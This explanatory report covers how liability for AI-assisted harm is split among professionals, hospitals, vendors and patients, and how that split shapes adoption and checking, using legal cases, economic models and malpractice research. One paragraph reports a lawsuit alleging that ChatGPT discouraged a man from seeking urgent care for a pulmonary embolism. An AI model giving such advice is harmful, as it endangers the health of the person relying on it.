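# How liability shapes who uses AI and how carefully they check it

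## Who can be made to pay when AI-assisted work causes harm?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to someone else. When a doctor, lawyer or engineer uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system at work and the work injures somebody, the loss can fall on the system's operators (the professional and the firm or hospital that employs them), on the company that developed or supplied the system (the vendor), or on the client, who in medicine is the patient. How the loss is divided determines whether the injured person gets any money. It also affects how much reason each party has to use AI and to check its output. Much of the American legal discussion concerns medicine, so this section starts with a hospital.

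*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, presents a teaching case about a hospital that uses an AI tool called VitalSign to catch early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the bedside nurse, Ms. Dee, when the predicted risk reaches 25%. Before VitalSign, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler risk calculator. Suppose the tool puts one patient, Mr. Park, at 18%, so no alert sounds. Ms. Dee does not screen him herself, and no one recognises the sepsis in time to save his foot. Whom can he sue?

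### The nurse and the hospital

His claim against Ms. Dee would be for negligence, which makes her liable only if her conduct fell below the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a reasonably careful member of her profession. He would have to prove, as more likely than not, that she owed him a duty, that she fell short of the standard, that this caused his injury, and that the injury is real. Duty and injury are easy to prove here, so the dispute would be over the standard and the cause. Ms. Dee has a decent defence if careful nurses elsewhere rely on such alerts and skip the manual screen, but not if they still look for fever and confusion. Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that models perform well on some groups of patients and badly on others, so a plaintiff will struggle to show that a clinician should have known that a particular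 output was unreliable for a particular patient.

Ms. Dee cannot defend herself by saying the software made the decision. The software has no licence and no legal duty to Mr. Park, so the duty stays with the professional, whatever tool they use. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most US states health care providers remain liable when they use an AI tool, just as they are without one.

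The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, thinks this is unfair because much of how clinical AI is built and deployed lies outside a physician's control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). One of its examples is a plausible treatment recommendation that rests on incomplete laboratory results, where the physician may have no way to check the inputs (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The objection is good in cases like that, though negligence law already partly accounts for it, since a clinician who could not reasonably have caught the error has not been careless. It is much weaker in Mr. Park's case, because a nurse could have examined him.

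The hospital is the more promising defendant. An employer pays for the negligence of its employees when they act within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and most nurses are employees. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors. To hold the hospital liable for their negligence, the patient usually has to show that it presented the doctor as its own. Mr. Park can also challenge the hospital's own choices, for example if it dropped the start-of-shift screen to save time or never tested whether 25% was a sensible threshold for its patients. Mello and Guha describe a suit of this kind, *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope.

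### The vendor

Mr. Park has two main routes against VitalSign's vendor. He can claim negligence again, this time in how the company built or tested the tool. Or he can use product liability, the body of law on defective goods. Strict liability, under which a party pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, usually arises in product liability cases. In its classic form, a maker pays for harm caused by a dangerous defect even if it took every possible care. But the product must have a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings.

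The 18% score shows why that requirement is hard to meet. If VitalSign's predictions are accurate, about 18 in 100 patients with Mr. Park's score develop sepsis, and the tool is set not to give an alert for any of them. A missed case therefore doesn't prove that anything is broken. Mr. Park would need to show that the threshold, the training data or the instructions were at fault, and he has little access to any of them.

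Mello and Guha report that judges have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object, and that most states require a plaintiff to show that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. Federal law also blocks some state claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed. This barrier is limited, because the Supreme Court has applied it to devices that went through the agency's most demanding approval process, and by 2024 nearly all AI devices on the US market had gone through a less demanding one.

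According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, American software vendors long used warranty disclaimers and contractual limits to keep their liability small, and courts helped by applying negligence law to them sparingly. IAPP also says this protection is weakening. After a large data breach at Marriott, a federal judge found that Accenture, the hotel chain's technology contractor, owed its own duty of care to Marriott's customers.

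Short accounts of the leading medical case make the vendor's contract look more decisive than it was. FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* carries the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic's staff ran the tests, HeartWise entered the data into its software, and the resulting report put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. A nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition. (The software applied fixed screening protocols and was nothing like a modern AI model.)

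The HeartWise case is weak authority for the idea that a vendor can use a licence to avoid responsibility for bad software, because nobody proved that the software was bad. Bettelheim says the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The court did rely on that term, but it also found that the widow had presented no evidence that HeartWise entered data wrongly or that its protocols were inaccurate. Her own cardiology expert said that the program suited people in their fifties, and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. HeartWise could still be liable for fraud, because the court revived the widow's claim about its advertising. The court also revived the negligence claims against the two doctors, because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss them.

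There is little other case law. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth studying on physical injury from AI or other software, including cases outside medicine. The courts in those cases did not distinguish AI from ordinary software. In November 2026, experts were still telling Bettelheim, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* likewise finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers. The case counts cover only written opinions, and parties settle many disputes privately, so the counts are a poor guide to how often anyone pays.

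Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly does not need new law. Mr. Park would have trouble proving that the missed alert caused the harm, because some sepsis patients lose a limb even with prompt treatment, but malpractice courts have long handled that kind of doubt. Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help plaintiffs, because they could argue that the product fell short of what its maker intended instead of having to design a better one.

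The vendor's position also changes when no professional stands between it and the user. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive. According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), Winters alleges in the filing that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Unlike HeartWise, OpenAI has no doctor to point to as the person who made the final decision.

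If every claim fails, Mr. Park bears his lost wages, the cost of the care he will need, and the loss of his foot, though health insurance may cover some of the bills. The result is the same if he wins against a party that is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay.

### Exposure

What a party owes on paper is a bad predictor of how it will behave. A better one is its exposure, the loss it can expect to bear if harm occurs:

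exposure = chance of a claim × chance of losing it × amount actually paid, plus discipline and damage to reputation

The legal rule mostly affects the chance that a defendant loses once someone brings a claim. The chance of a claim depends on practical matters, such as whether Mr. Park ever learns that a tool scored him at 18%. The amount paid depends on assets, insurance, and contracts that shift costs through an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) or a liability cap. Professional discipline applies to people with licences. A nursing board can suspend Ms. Dee, and insurance can't transfer that penalty to someone else, whereas a software company has no such licence to lose. Anyone's reputation can suffer, and a vendor may lose hospital customers even if it wins in court.

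The parties can face very different costs, as these invented figures illustrate. The injury costs $1,000,000, and the figures exclude legal fees, discipline and damage to reputation.

| Party | Chance that it pays | Payment if it does | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Dee | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Hospital | 4% | $900,000 | $36,000 |
| Vendor | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |

The three expected payments total $41,500. Mr. Park bears the other $958,500 on average, although he had no say in the decisions that led to the injury.

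Exposure in this sense assumes that harm has already happened. The expected liability cost of using the tool is that exposure multiplied by the chance of harm. Mello and Guha's framework for hospitals covers both. Its first three factors are how likely the tool is to err, how likely someone is to catch the error in time, and how bad the injury would be if no one did. The fourth is how likely the injured person is to win compensation.

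Exposure to liability can be uneven in two ways. One is that some parties are more exposed than others, as in the table. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. That finding is about perceptions of blame, which may not match what courts order anyone to pay.

Liability also differs between using AI and not using it. Suppose an AI system recommends an unusual dose to a doctor. If she gives the customary dose and the patient does badly, she is usually safe because she met the standard of care, even if the system was right. If she follows the system and it was wrong, she has departed from the standard and will probably be liable. Under these rules, the legally safest way for her to use AI is to confirm what she already planned to do. But as AI tools spread, following them may become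 part of the standard of care, and Mello and Guha warn that failing to adopt a new tool could eventually count as the harmful decision.

People who face more liability are not necessarily more reluctant to use AI. A surgeon who would bear the whole cost of a mistake, with or without AI, has a liability reason to use a tool that reduces mistakes. A radiologist who faces only a small liability may still refuse a tool if she faces that liability only when she uses it.

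### Care and activity level

Economists who study accidents distinguish between care, which is how carefully someone acts, and activity level, which is how often they act. For AI, the most important form of care is verification, the effort spent checking whether an output is right before acting on it. Activity level is the number of patients, contracts or tax returns for which the operator uses the system.

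The standard test for care compares costs. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote it as a formula: an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident times the resulting loss. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, it is more useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a manual sepsis screen costs $5 of a nurse's time per patient and prevents one $1,000,000 injury in every 100,000 patients. It prevents $10 of expected harm per patient, so it is worth doing. If a better model leaves only one such injury in 400,000 patients for the nurse to catch, the screen prevents only $2.50 of expected harm per patient and is no longer worth its cost. Less checking can therefore be the right response to a better tool, and a hospital is not careless merely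 because it stops checking.

Negligence law handles activity level badly. A court can ask whether Ms. Dee should have examined Mr. Park, but it will seldom ask whether the hospital should have run VitalSign on ten wards instead of forty, even though adding a ward is cheap and every ward brings more missed cases. A hospital that takes all the precautions worth taking owes nothing for the cases it still misses, however many wards it covers. Under strict liability it would pay for those too, so its bill would grow with every ward it added.

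## How does a party's share of the loss change its decision to use AI and to check it?

Suppose a law firm can use AI to draft a certain kind of contract, saving $1,500 of labour on each one. Mistakes cost clients an average of $1,000 per contract when the firm's lawyers draft without AI, $2,000 when nobody checks the AI's draft, and $400 when a lawyer checks it. Each check costs the firm $600. These figures are invented, and the table treats the labour saving as a negative cost.

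| Choice | Firm's own costs | Expected harm to clients | Total cost | Cost to a firm that bears 20% of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Unchecked AI | −$1,500 | $2,000 | $500 | −$1,100 |
| Checked AI | −$900 | $400 | −$500 | −$820 |

Using AI and checking it has the lowest total cost, counting both the firm's costs and its clients' losses. A firm that bears all of the harm faces that total cost, so it also chooses to use AI and check it. The check costs $600 and prevents $1,600 of harm, so it saves the firm money only if the firm bears more than 37.5% of the harm (600/1,600). A firm that bears 20% skips the check, which saves it $280 per contract but leaves the firm and its clients $1,000 worse off in total. The firm's share doesn't affect whether it uses AI here, because AI is cheaper for the firm at every share from zero to 100%.

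Liability can also discourage a firm from using AI. Suppose the labour saving is only $800, and the firm pays nothing for mistakes in its customary unaided drafting but pays in full for AI errors. The total cost is now $1,000 without AI, $1,200 with unchecked AI and $200 with checked AI, so checked AI is still best overall. But the firm itself pays $200 if it uses AI and checks it, and nothing if it avoids AI. It therefore rejects AI, which makes the total cost $800 higher per contract than with checked AI. The doctor who is legally safe as long as she gives the customary dose is in a similar position.

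If the firm stays protected for unaided work, its choice depends on how much of the harm from AI errors it bears. Below 37.5%, it uses AI unchecked, which is worse than using no AI. Between 37.5% and 50%, it uses AI and checks it. Above 50%, it returns to unaided drafting. A lawmaker who raises liability for AI errors to encourage checking could therefore go past 50% and push the firm back to unaided drafting, which has a higher error rate than checked AI. Making firms liable for unaided mistakes as well would avoid this. Even if the firm paid in full for AI errors, it would choose checked AI once it also bore more than 20% of the harm from unaided work.

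### How checking varies with the share

Most checking isn't a yes-or-no choice, since a lawyer can skim a draft or spend a day on it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) let the amount vary in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper about what happens when AI makes work cheap but people still have to verify it. In their model, an operator keeps checking until a little more would cost it more than it gains:

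cost of a little more checking = ϑ × the harm to society that it prevents

Here ϑ (theta) is the fraction of that harm the operator would otherwise bear. The model assumes that each extra unit of checking costs more than the last, so the operator checks less as ϑ falls and stops checking as ϑ approaches zero. If the cost of each extra unit rises in a straight line and each unit prevents the same harm, an operator that bears 30% of the harm does 30% of the checking that society would want.

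Weak courts are one reason for a low ϑ. Another is that one firm's checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms use for free. An operator that paid for every injury its own AI caused could therefore still check too little. In a related part of the paper, a firm sets a verification budget that rises with its liability and the amount of AI work it deploys, and falls as the AI gets better at doing what people intend. Catalini and colleagues only sketch these extensions and leave the full treatment for a later version, so the model defines the mechanism precisely but does not show how large it is.

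The person who checks AI output usually isn't the one who bears the loss from an error. A firm may bear the whole loss while the employee risks a bad review. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this gap in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. Their worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. In their main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its own payoff. The institution therefore wants more checking than the worker chooses to do. Even a perfectly rational worker who knows how good the AI is can make the institution worse off by using it.

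They also find that behaviour changes abruptly. The worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to how much work goes to the AI, so the best choice is to hand over all of it or none. A slight difference in checking skill can switch a worker from one to the other. Similarly, in the contract example, a firm that bears 37% of the harm never checks and one that bears 38% always does. If real firms behave like this, a modest change in liability could greatly change behaviour at the few firms near a threshold without affecting most others.

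### When operators cannot see how much the vendor invests

So far we have treated the AI's accuracy as fixed, but vendors decide how much to spend on it, and their customers can rarely see what they spent. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) ask in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* who should pay for harm in this situation. One example in their revised version (2026) is a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or take it to trial. Settling is safe, while a trial earns her more but harms the client if the case is weak.

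The figures below come from the paper's numerical example, read as thousands of dollars. A trial earns the lawyer an extra $4,000. There is a 30% chance that the case is weak, and then a trial costs the client $20,000 and the lawyer $4,000 in damage to her reputation, which includes her distress at having harmed a client. Nobody else can take on that $4,000 for her. If she also had to cover the client's loss, she would lose an average of $3,200 by going to trial, so without more information she would settle.

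She can buy an AI system that recommends settlement or trial. The system's reliability is the chance that the information behind its recommendation is sound. If it is sound, the recommendation is right; otherwise the system is hallucinating, and its recommendation is right only half the time. A system that is 60% reliable is therefore right 80% of the time. When it recommends a trial, the chance that the case is weak falls from 30% to just under 10%.

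The lawyer can then spend $200 to check the recommendation. The check catches 80% of hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. It doesn't show which option is right, so if she finds a hallucination, she ignores the AI and settles. If she finds none, she goes to trial, knowing she may have missed one.

Under operator liability, the lawyer pays for the client's loss. Under vendor liability, the vendor pays if the lawyer followed the AI's recommendation, and the lawyer pays if she went to trial without the AI or against its advice. When a system that is 60% reliable recommends a trial, her expected gain before subtracting the price of the AI is as follows.

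| Lawyer's choice | Operator liability | Vendor liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to trial without checking | $1,677 | $3,613 |
| Check, and go to trial only if nothing turns up | $2,303 | $2,690 |

Under operator liability, she checks. This is also the right choice for society, because she bears every cost that the decision creates. Under vendor liability, she doesn't check, because a check would mostly benefit the vendor and might stop her from earning the $4,000.

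The right amount of checking depends on how reliable the AI is. In this example, a liable lawyer ignores the AI if it is less than 14% reliable, checks it between 14% and 89%, and follows it unchecked above 89%. If the vendor is liable instead, she never checks the AI and goes to trial whenever it recommends doing so, however unreliable it is.

If a lost trial would cost a lawyer $20,000 in reputation instead of $4,000, she checks systems that are between 25% and 96% reliable under operator liability, and between 10% and 83% reliable under vendor liability. At this higher stake, vendor liability leads to too much checking of poor systems and too little of good ones. She uses a system that is 15% reliable, though it isn't worth using, because the vendor will cover the client's loss, and she checks it to protect her reputation. She doesn't check a system that is 90% reliable, though it is worth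 checking, because the risk to her reputation alone isn't enough to make her do so.

De Chiara and colleagues also say that vendor liability can deter an operator with a reputation to protect from using a system that she would have used and checked if she were liable herself. This doesn't follow from their assumptions. If the system's reliability and price stay fixed, moving the client's loss to the vendor can't reduce what the operator, here a lawyer, gains from checking and then going to trial. She gains nothing from settling under either rule, so a system that was worth using before the change is still worth using afterwards. In their proof, the result holds if the check catches more than a certain fraction of hallucinations, but that fraction is 100% or more in the cases the proof covers.

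Vendor liability can still reduce adoption through the price. In the first version of the example, lawyers who are liable buy the system once it is 14% reliable. If the vendor is liable instead, it won't sell the system until it is about 23% reliable, because lawyers would follow the system unchecked and wouldn't pay enough to cover the resulting claims and the cost of improving it.

### Why the best rule changes as AI improves

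Operator liability leads the lawyer to check as carefully as she should, but it gives the vendor no reason to invest in accuracy. She can't see how much the vendor spent, so the price she will pay depends on how reliable she expects the system to be. Extra spending on accuracy would therefore reduce the vendor's profit without raising the price. She knows this, so she expects only the reliability that comes free from public research and pays accordingly. If she could observe the system's true reliability, she would pay more for a better one, and operator liability would produce both the right checking and the right investment.

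Making the vendor liable gives it a direct reason to invest in reliability. In the example, one extra percentage point of reliability saves the vendor $30 per case in expected claims if lawyers don't check, but only $6 if they do, because they already catch 80% of the hallucinations. Checking is partly a substitute for accuracy, and De Chiara and colleagues find that a vendor may sell a less accurate system than it should when people are better at catching errors. Even a liable vendor invests too little, because it ignores how accuracy benefits the lawyer, including by protecting her reputation.

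Which rule is better therefore depends on how reliable the technology already is. Under the paper's assumed investment costs, a system with a baseline reliability of 40% is worth $812 per case under operator liability and $604 under vendor liability, after subtracting all harm and costs. At 80%, the figures are $2,044 and $2,189. Vendor liability becomes the better rule at about 65%, well below the reliability at which lawyers would stop checking, because the improvements it encourages vendors to make are then worth more than the checks that operator liability encourages.

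These percentages depend on invented costs, so they shouldn't guide policy. A real AI system could also be past the switching point for one task and short of it for another, while a court or legislature usually sets one rule for both. De Chiara and colleagues find vendor liability better in every case where the risky option would be worth taking even without AI. In these cases, operators take the risky option without checking when the AI recommends it, whichever rule applies, and only vendor liability makes the system more accurate.

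### Protecting operators who check

De Chiara and colleagues also study a conditional rule that makes the operator liable unless she checked, in which case the vendor pays. It works much like negligence, with the check as the standard of care. It produces more checking than either of the other rules, and some of that checking is wasted. With $4,000 of reputation at stake, the lawyer checks systems that are up to 93% reliable, although checking stops being worth its cost at 89%. Between those figures, she checks because doing so moves the client's loss to the vendor, which is worth more to her than the harm the check prevents.

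The rule can fail in a worse way if a court can verify that the lawyer checked the AI's output but not what she found. A lawyer with little reputation at stake can then run the check, discover a hallucination, go to trial anyway and leave the vendor to pay for the loss. In the example, she would do this with systems up to 95% reliable, and her documented checks would not prevent any losses.

The vendor also has no reason to improve a system further once it is so reliable that operators wouldn't check it even to shift the loss, because they then stop checking and become liable again. At intermediate levels of reliability, though, the conditional rule does well. If courts can verify checks, operator liability can beat both alternatives only when checking is worthwhile, reliability is in the middle range, the operator has little reputation to lose, and nobody can prove what a check found. The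 authors concede that courts may often be unable to verify checks, and that the litigation could cost more than it is worth.

### Users who trust the AI too much

The lawyer in that model can't see what the vendor spent, but she guesses the system's reliability correctly. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study users who overestimate it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. In their model the AI predicts something like whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor's job is to work out whether treatment would help if the patient does. She puts in more thought until

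cost of a little more thought = her share of the loss × her estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong × the chance that treatment would bring no benefit × the harm from treating by mistake

A doctor's incentive to think hard about a case depends on her share of the loss multiplied by her estimate of the AI's error rate. If she bears the whole loss but believes that the AI is wrong 5% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, she thinks exactly as hard as an unbiased doctor who bears half the loss. Making her fully liable would therefore create only half the intended incentive.

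Without the bias, Obidzinski and Oytana find that full user liability is best. The vendor invests the right amount because, unlike in the lawyer's case, users respond to the system's actual accuracy and pay for improvements. With the bias, sharing the loss with the vendor can be better, even though a smaller share directly makes the doctor think less when she already thinks too little. Sharing can improve her effort only if it also leads the vendor to sell a less accurate system, and the care this adds outweighs the effect of her smaller share.

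Sharing the loss may also correct how much the vendor invests in accuracy. When users overestimate how much each improvement helps them, the vendor spends too much, because it can charge for benefits they only imagine. Giving the vendor a share of the loss then brings its spending down towards the right level. When users underestimate improvements, the vendor spends too little, and a share of the loss may push its spending in either direction. The model therefore gives only limited support to the common argument that vendors should pay more because users trust AI too much. To apply the model, a lawmaker would need to know how users' trust changes as a system improves, which the authors say probably varies between systems and settings.

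They also find that the effect through the user's effort tends to matter more for very accurate AI. This effect depends on the size of the overestimate relative to the true error rate. A user who overestimates accuracy by half a percentage point underestimates the error rate by a twentieth if the system is 90% accurate, but by half if it is 99% accurate.

Some users have the opposite bias and distrust algorithms. In this model, they put in too much effort if they use the AI. If their distrust is strong enough, the vendor may not develop the AI, even when it would have reduced harm.

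### Why dividing one loss cannot motivate everyone

De Chiara and colleagues briefly consider splitting liability between the operator and the vendor. They find that a larger share for the operator improves checking but reduces the vendor's investment. The shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the operator and the vendor can't both bear the full loss.

In the example of the law firm with the $1,500 labour saving, suppose the vendor can spend $150 per contract on testing that halves the harm, to $1,000 for unchecked drafts and $200 for checked ones, and the firm can't tell whether the vendor has done it. The total cost is lowest, at −$550, if the vendor tests and the firm checks. It is −$500 if the firm only checks and −$350 if the vendor only tests. But when the firm checks, testing prevents only $200 of harm, so the vendor will pay $150 for it only if it bears more than 75% of the harm.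 When the vendor tests, checking prevents $800 of harm, so the firm will pay $600 for it only if it also bears more than 75%. For both to take precautions, their shares would have to total more than 150% of the harm. If they split the harm evenly, each does best to skip its own precaution when it expects the other party to take one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, argues that any party able to reduce the harm will invest too little in doing so if it faces no liability. Its example is an AI agent built from several companies' parts. The person who approves the last step faces liability, but the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error does not. Giving that designer a small share of the loss would help, but the contract example shows that a small share may not be enough.

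One solution is to make who pays depend on what each party did. Suppose the firm owes the whole loss if it skipped the check, and the vendor owes the whole loss if the firm checked. With a tested system, the firm would face $1,000 of expected liability if it skipped the check, so it spends $600 to check. The vendor then bears all the remaining harm, so it spends $150 to save $200. The main advantage of this rule is that each party faces the full loss when it decides what to do, even though the client receives only one payment. But the rule depends on a court being able to tell whether the firm checked.

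Losses that don't go to the client can also take the total above 100%. A lawyer who damages her reputation or faces suspension suffers a loss on top of any compensation she pays, and this doesn't reduce what anyone else bears. Obidzinski and Oytana mention Shavell's proposal that, in a world of autonomous vehicles, those responsible for an accident would pay damages to the state. These payments needn't match what victims lose, so in principle each party could face the full cost of an accident.

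The parties may also undo the legal division of the loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how making the supplier of an AI model liable for accidents affects the supplier and the firms that build on its model. In one case, the supplier raises its fees to cover the liability, and everyone's safety spending and profits stay the same. There, the two sides bargain over the fee and the downstream firm's safety spending together, so they can agree on a sensible level of safety whoever is liable. In the lawyer's case they can't, because she can't see the vendor's spending and the vendor may be unable to prove whether she checked. Legal liability matters most where the parties can't write safety spending and checking into a contract or verify them afterwards.

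### Testing the assumptions

All these results depend on what people know about the AI and their own checking. The lawyer in De Chiara and colleagues' model knows that her check catches 80% of hallucinations. If it caught only 40% and she still believed it caught 80%, she would start using the system once it was 14% reliable, although it would be worth using only once it was 28% reliable. More liability wouldn't correct this, because she already bears the whole loss and has misjudged how good her checks are.

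Real checkers make this kind of mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults, so they missed defects that produced no visible error while remaining confident in the agent's work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians worse overall, but it does suggest that a model that assumes users are well informed leaves out a large source of harm.

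An operator may not be able to judge how much to check from an accuracy figure, even a correct one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also compares two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A firm choosing between them on accuracy alone could badly misjudge its labour costs.

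De Chiara and colleagues assume that everyone is risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses. But the $400 of expected harm from a checked contract might be a 1 in 2,500 chance of a $1,000,000 claim, and a lawyer with no insurance could reasonably fear that far more than a certain bill of $400. She might check more than the average harm justifies, or avoid AI if the law protects her from liability for unaided work. But if she is equally liable for mistakes in unaided work, and that work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same claim, her fear of ruin is a reason to use the AI.

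De Chiara and colleagues also assume that everyone can pay their share of the loss, as do Obidzinski and Oytana. But a firm with $300,000 can't pay more than 30% of a $1,000,000 loss, even if it is liable for more, and in the contract example a 30% share is too little to make the firm check the AI.

Whether a firm checks depends on how courts treat checking as well as on the size of the firm's share. The 37.5% threshold assumes that the firm pays the same fraction of the harm whether or not it checked. If courts always cleared firms that had checked, checking would remove a firm's entire liability, so it would be worthwhile once firms that hadn't checked had to pay for more than 30% of the harm they caused. Unlike weak enforcement, uncertainty about the legal standard can make firms more careful. Obidzinski and Oytana note that when courts make mistakes about negligence, people often take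 more care than is efficient, because extra care makes a court less likely to wrongly find them at fault. But this happens only if courts can at least sometimes tell careful firms from careless ones. If a court is as likely to blame a firm that checked as one that didn't, the threshold goes back to 37.5%.

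## What has malpractice liability done to the way doctors practise?

Economists can check these models against the behaviour of American doctors. Malpractice insurance became scarce or expensive in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. As Sage and Underhill (2020) recount in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, medical societies responded by calling for tort reform, meaning state laws that make malpractice claims harder to bring, harder to prove or worth less. States passed these laws at different times, and courts later struck some down, so economists can compare doctors whose liability risk changed with doctors in other states whose risk did not.

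Most of the research concerns caps on noneconomic damages, the money a court awards for pain and suffering on top of medical bills and lost wages. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, review more than 100 results and give most weight to studies that follow states before and after a reform. Thirteen results from these studies measure how caps, or tort reform in general, affect doctors' malpractice risk. Ten show a reduction and none shows an increase. So caps usually lower doctors' malpractice risk, but it is harder to find out what doctors then do differently.

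Doctors' groups say that the threat of lawsuits causes defensive medicine, which is care given or withheld mainly to reduce the risk of being sued. It is called positive when the doctor does more, such as ordering a brain scan for a headache that is almost certainly harmless, and negative when the doctor does less, such as declining to operate on a frail patient who would probably benefit. Total spending is a poor measure of defensive medicine because the two kinds push spending in opposite directions. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, a Cato Institute brief, points out that tort reform could raise spending if it makes doctors more willing to take on risky work.

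### What doctors report

Surveys regularly find that doctors practise both kinds of defensive medicine. These surveys are good evidence that doctors worry about lawsuits, but poor evidence of how much care would change if the law changed. A doctor may order a scan partly because she fears a lawsuit, partly because the patient wants it and partly because the hospital earns money from it. She can truthfully report that the scan was defensive, yet she might still order it if nobody could sue her. Counting such scans therefore overstates the effect of liability. Doctors also know that tort reform campaigns use these surveys, so they have some reason to blame lawyers for tests that have other causes.

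Doctors' fear of being sued, as measured in surveys, is only loosely tied to the law. *Liability fears drive doctors to defensive medicine, study reaffirms* (2013) describes an analysis of 3,469 physicians' answers, in which defensive practice seemed to depend more on how much a doctor feared being sued than on the damage caps and insurance premiums in her state. Cautious doctors may both worry more about lawsuits and order more tests, whatever the law is, so the fear may not cause the defensive practice, although the headline says it does. According to Sage and Underhill, doctors get their beliefs about liability largely from rumour, anecdote, premiums and political messages, and their understanding of the law varies little with their actual exposure to liability.

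Surveys still provide some evidence, though. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999) describes work by Kessler and Mark McClellan that compared doctors' survey answers across states. In states that reformed their laws, doctors reported that malpractice pressure affected their practice less than before, relative to doctors elsewhere. Doctors who had recently faced a claim were more likely to say that they had changed how they practised.

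### Why insured doctors fear lawsuits

Doctors respond to liability even though they rarely pay the damages themselves. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, explain that insurers set a doctor's premium by her specialty and area, not by her own claims record, and that claims seldom exceed her coverage. But she can't insure against the time a lawsuit takes, the distress it causes or the harm to her reputation. Any payment made on her behalf to settle a malpractice claim also goes into a federal database that hospitals can search.

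Under the exposure formula, the chance of a claim matters to a doctor even when she would personally pay almost nothing. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite survey data in which 31% of physicians had been sued at some point in their careers, although more than 70% of those suits ended without a payment. A cap on damages therefore affects a doctor mostly by discouraging lawsuits.

Health insurance also encourages defensive medicine. If a patient's insurer pays for a scan, the doctor gains some legal protection at the insurer's expense. Malpractice insurance on its own might lead her to take too few precautions, but health insurance leads her to take too many of the kind that insurers pay for. Kessler argues that defensive medicine would probably not be an important social problem if health insurance didn't shield doctors and patients from the cost of care. Some evidence supports this. Among patients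 with milder heart disease, tort reform saved less money in areas where many people belonged to managed care plans, which already limited tests and procedures.

### Heart patients and tort reform

Modern research on this question began with Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996). The study covers essentially all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, who were hospitalised for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Kessler and McClellan measured hospital spending on each patient in the year after the illness began, then compared how that spending changed in states that reformed their malpractice laws and in states that didn't.

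Reforms that directly limited liability, such as damage caps, reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%. Rates of death within a year, later heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure hardly changed. The savings were larger for patients with ischaemic heart disease (a reduced blood supply to the heart) than for those who had had a heart attack. This is consistent with liability mattering most in borderline cases, because doctors have less choice in how to treat a heart attack. According to Kessler, the extra treatment caused by liability pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

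Kessler and McClellan later added data on claims to find out which part of a lawsuit doctors were reacting to. They estimated that cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would make treatment about 6% less intensive, and that resolving claims six months sooner would reduce hospital costs by 2.8%. They estimated that neither change would harm patients. These are projections, because no state had tried either reform, but they fit the idea that insured doctors dislike the process of being sued at least as much as the payout.

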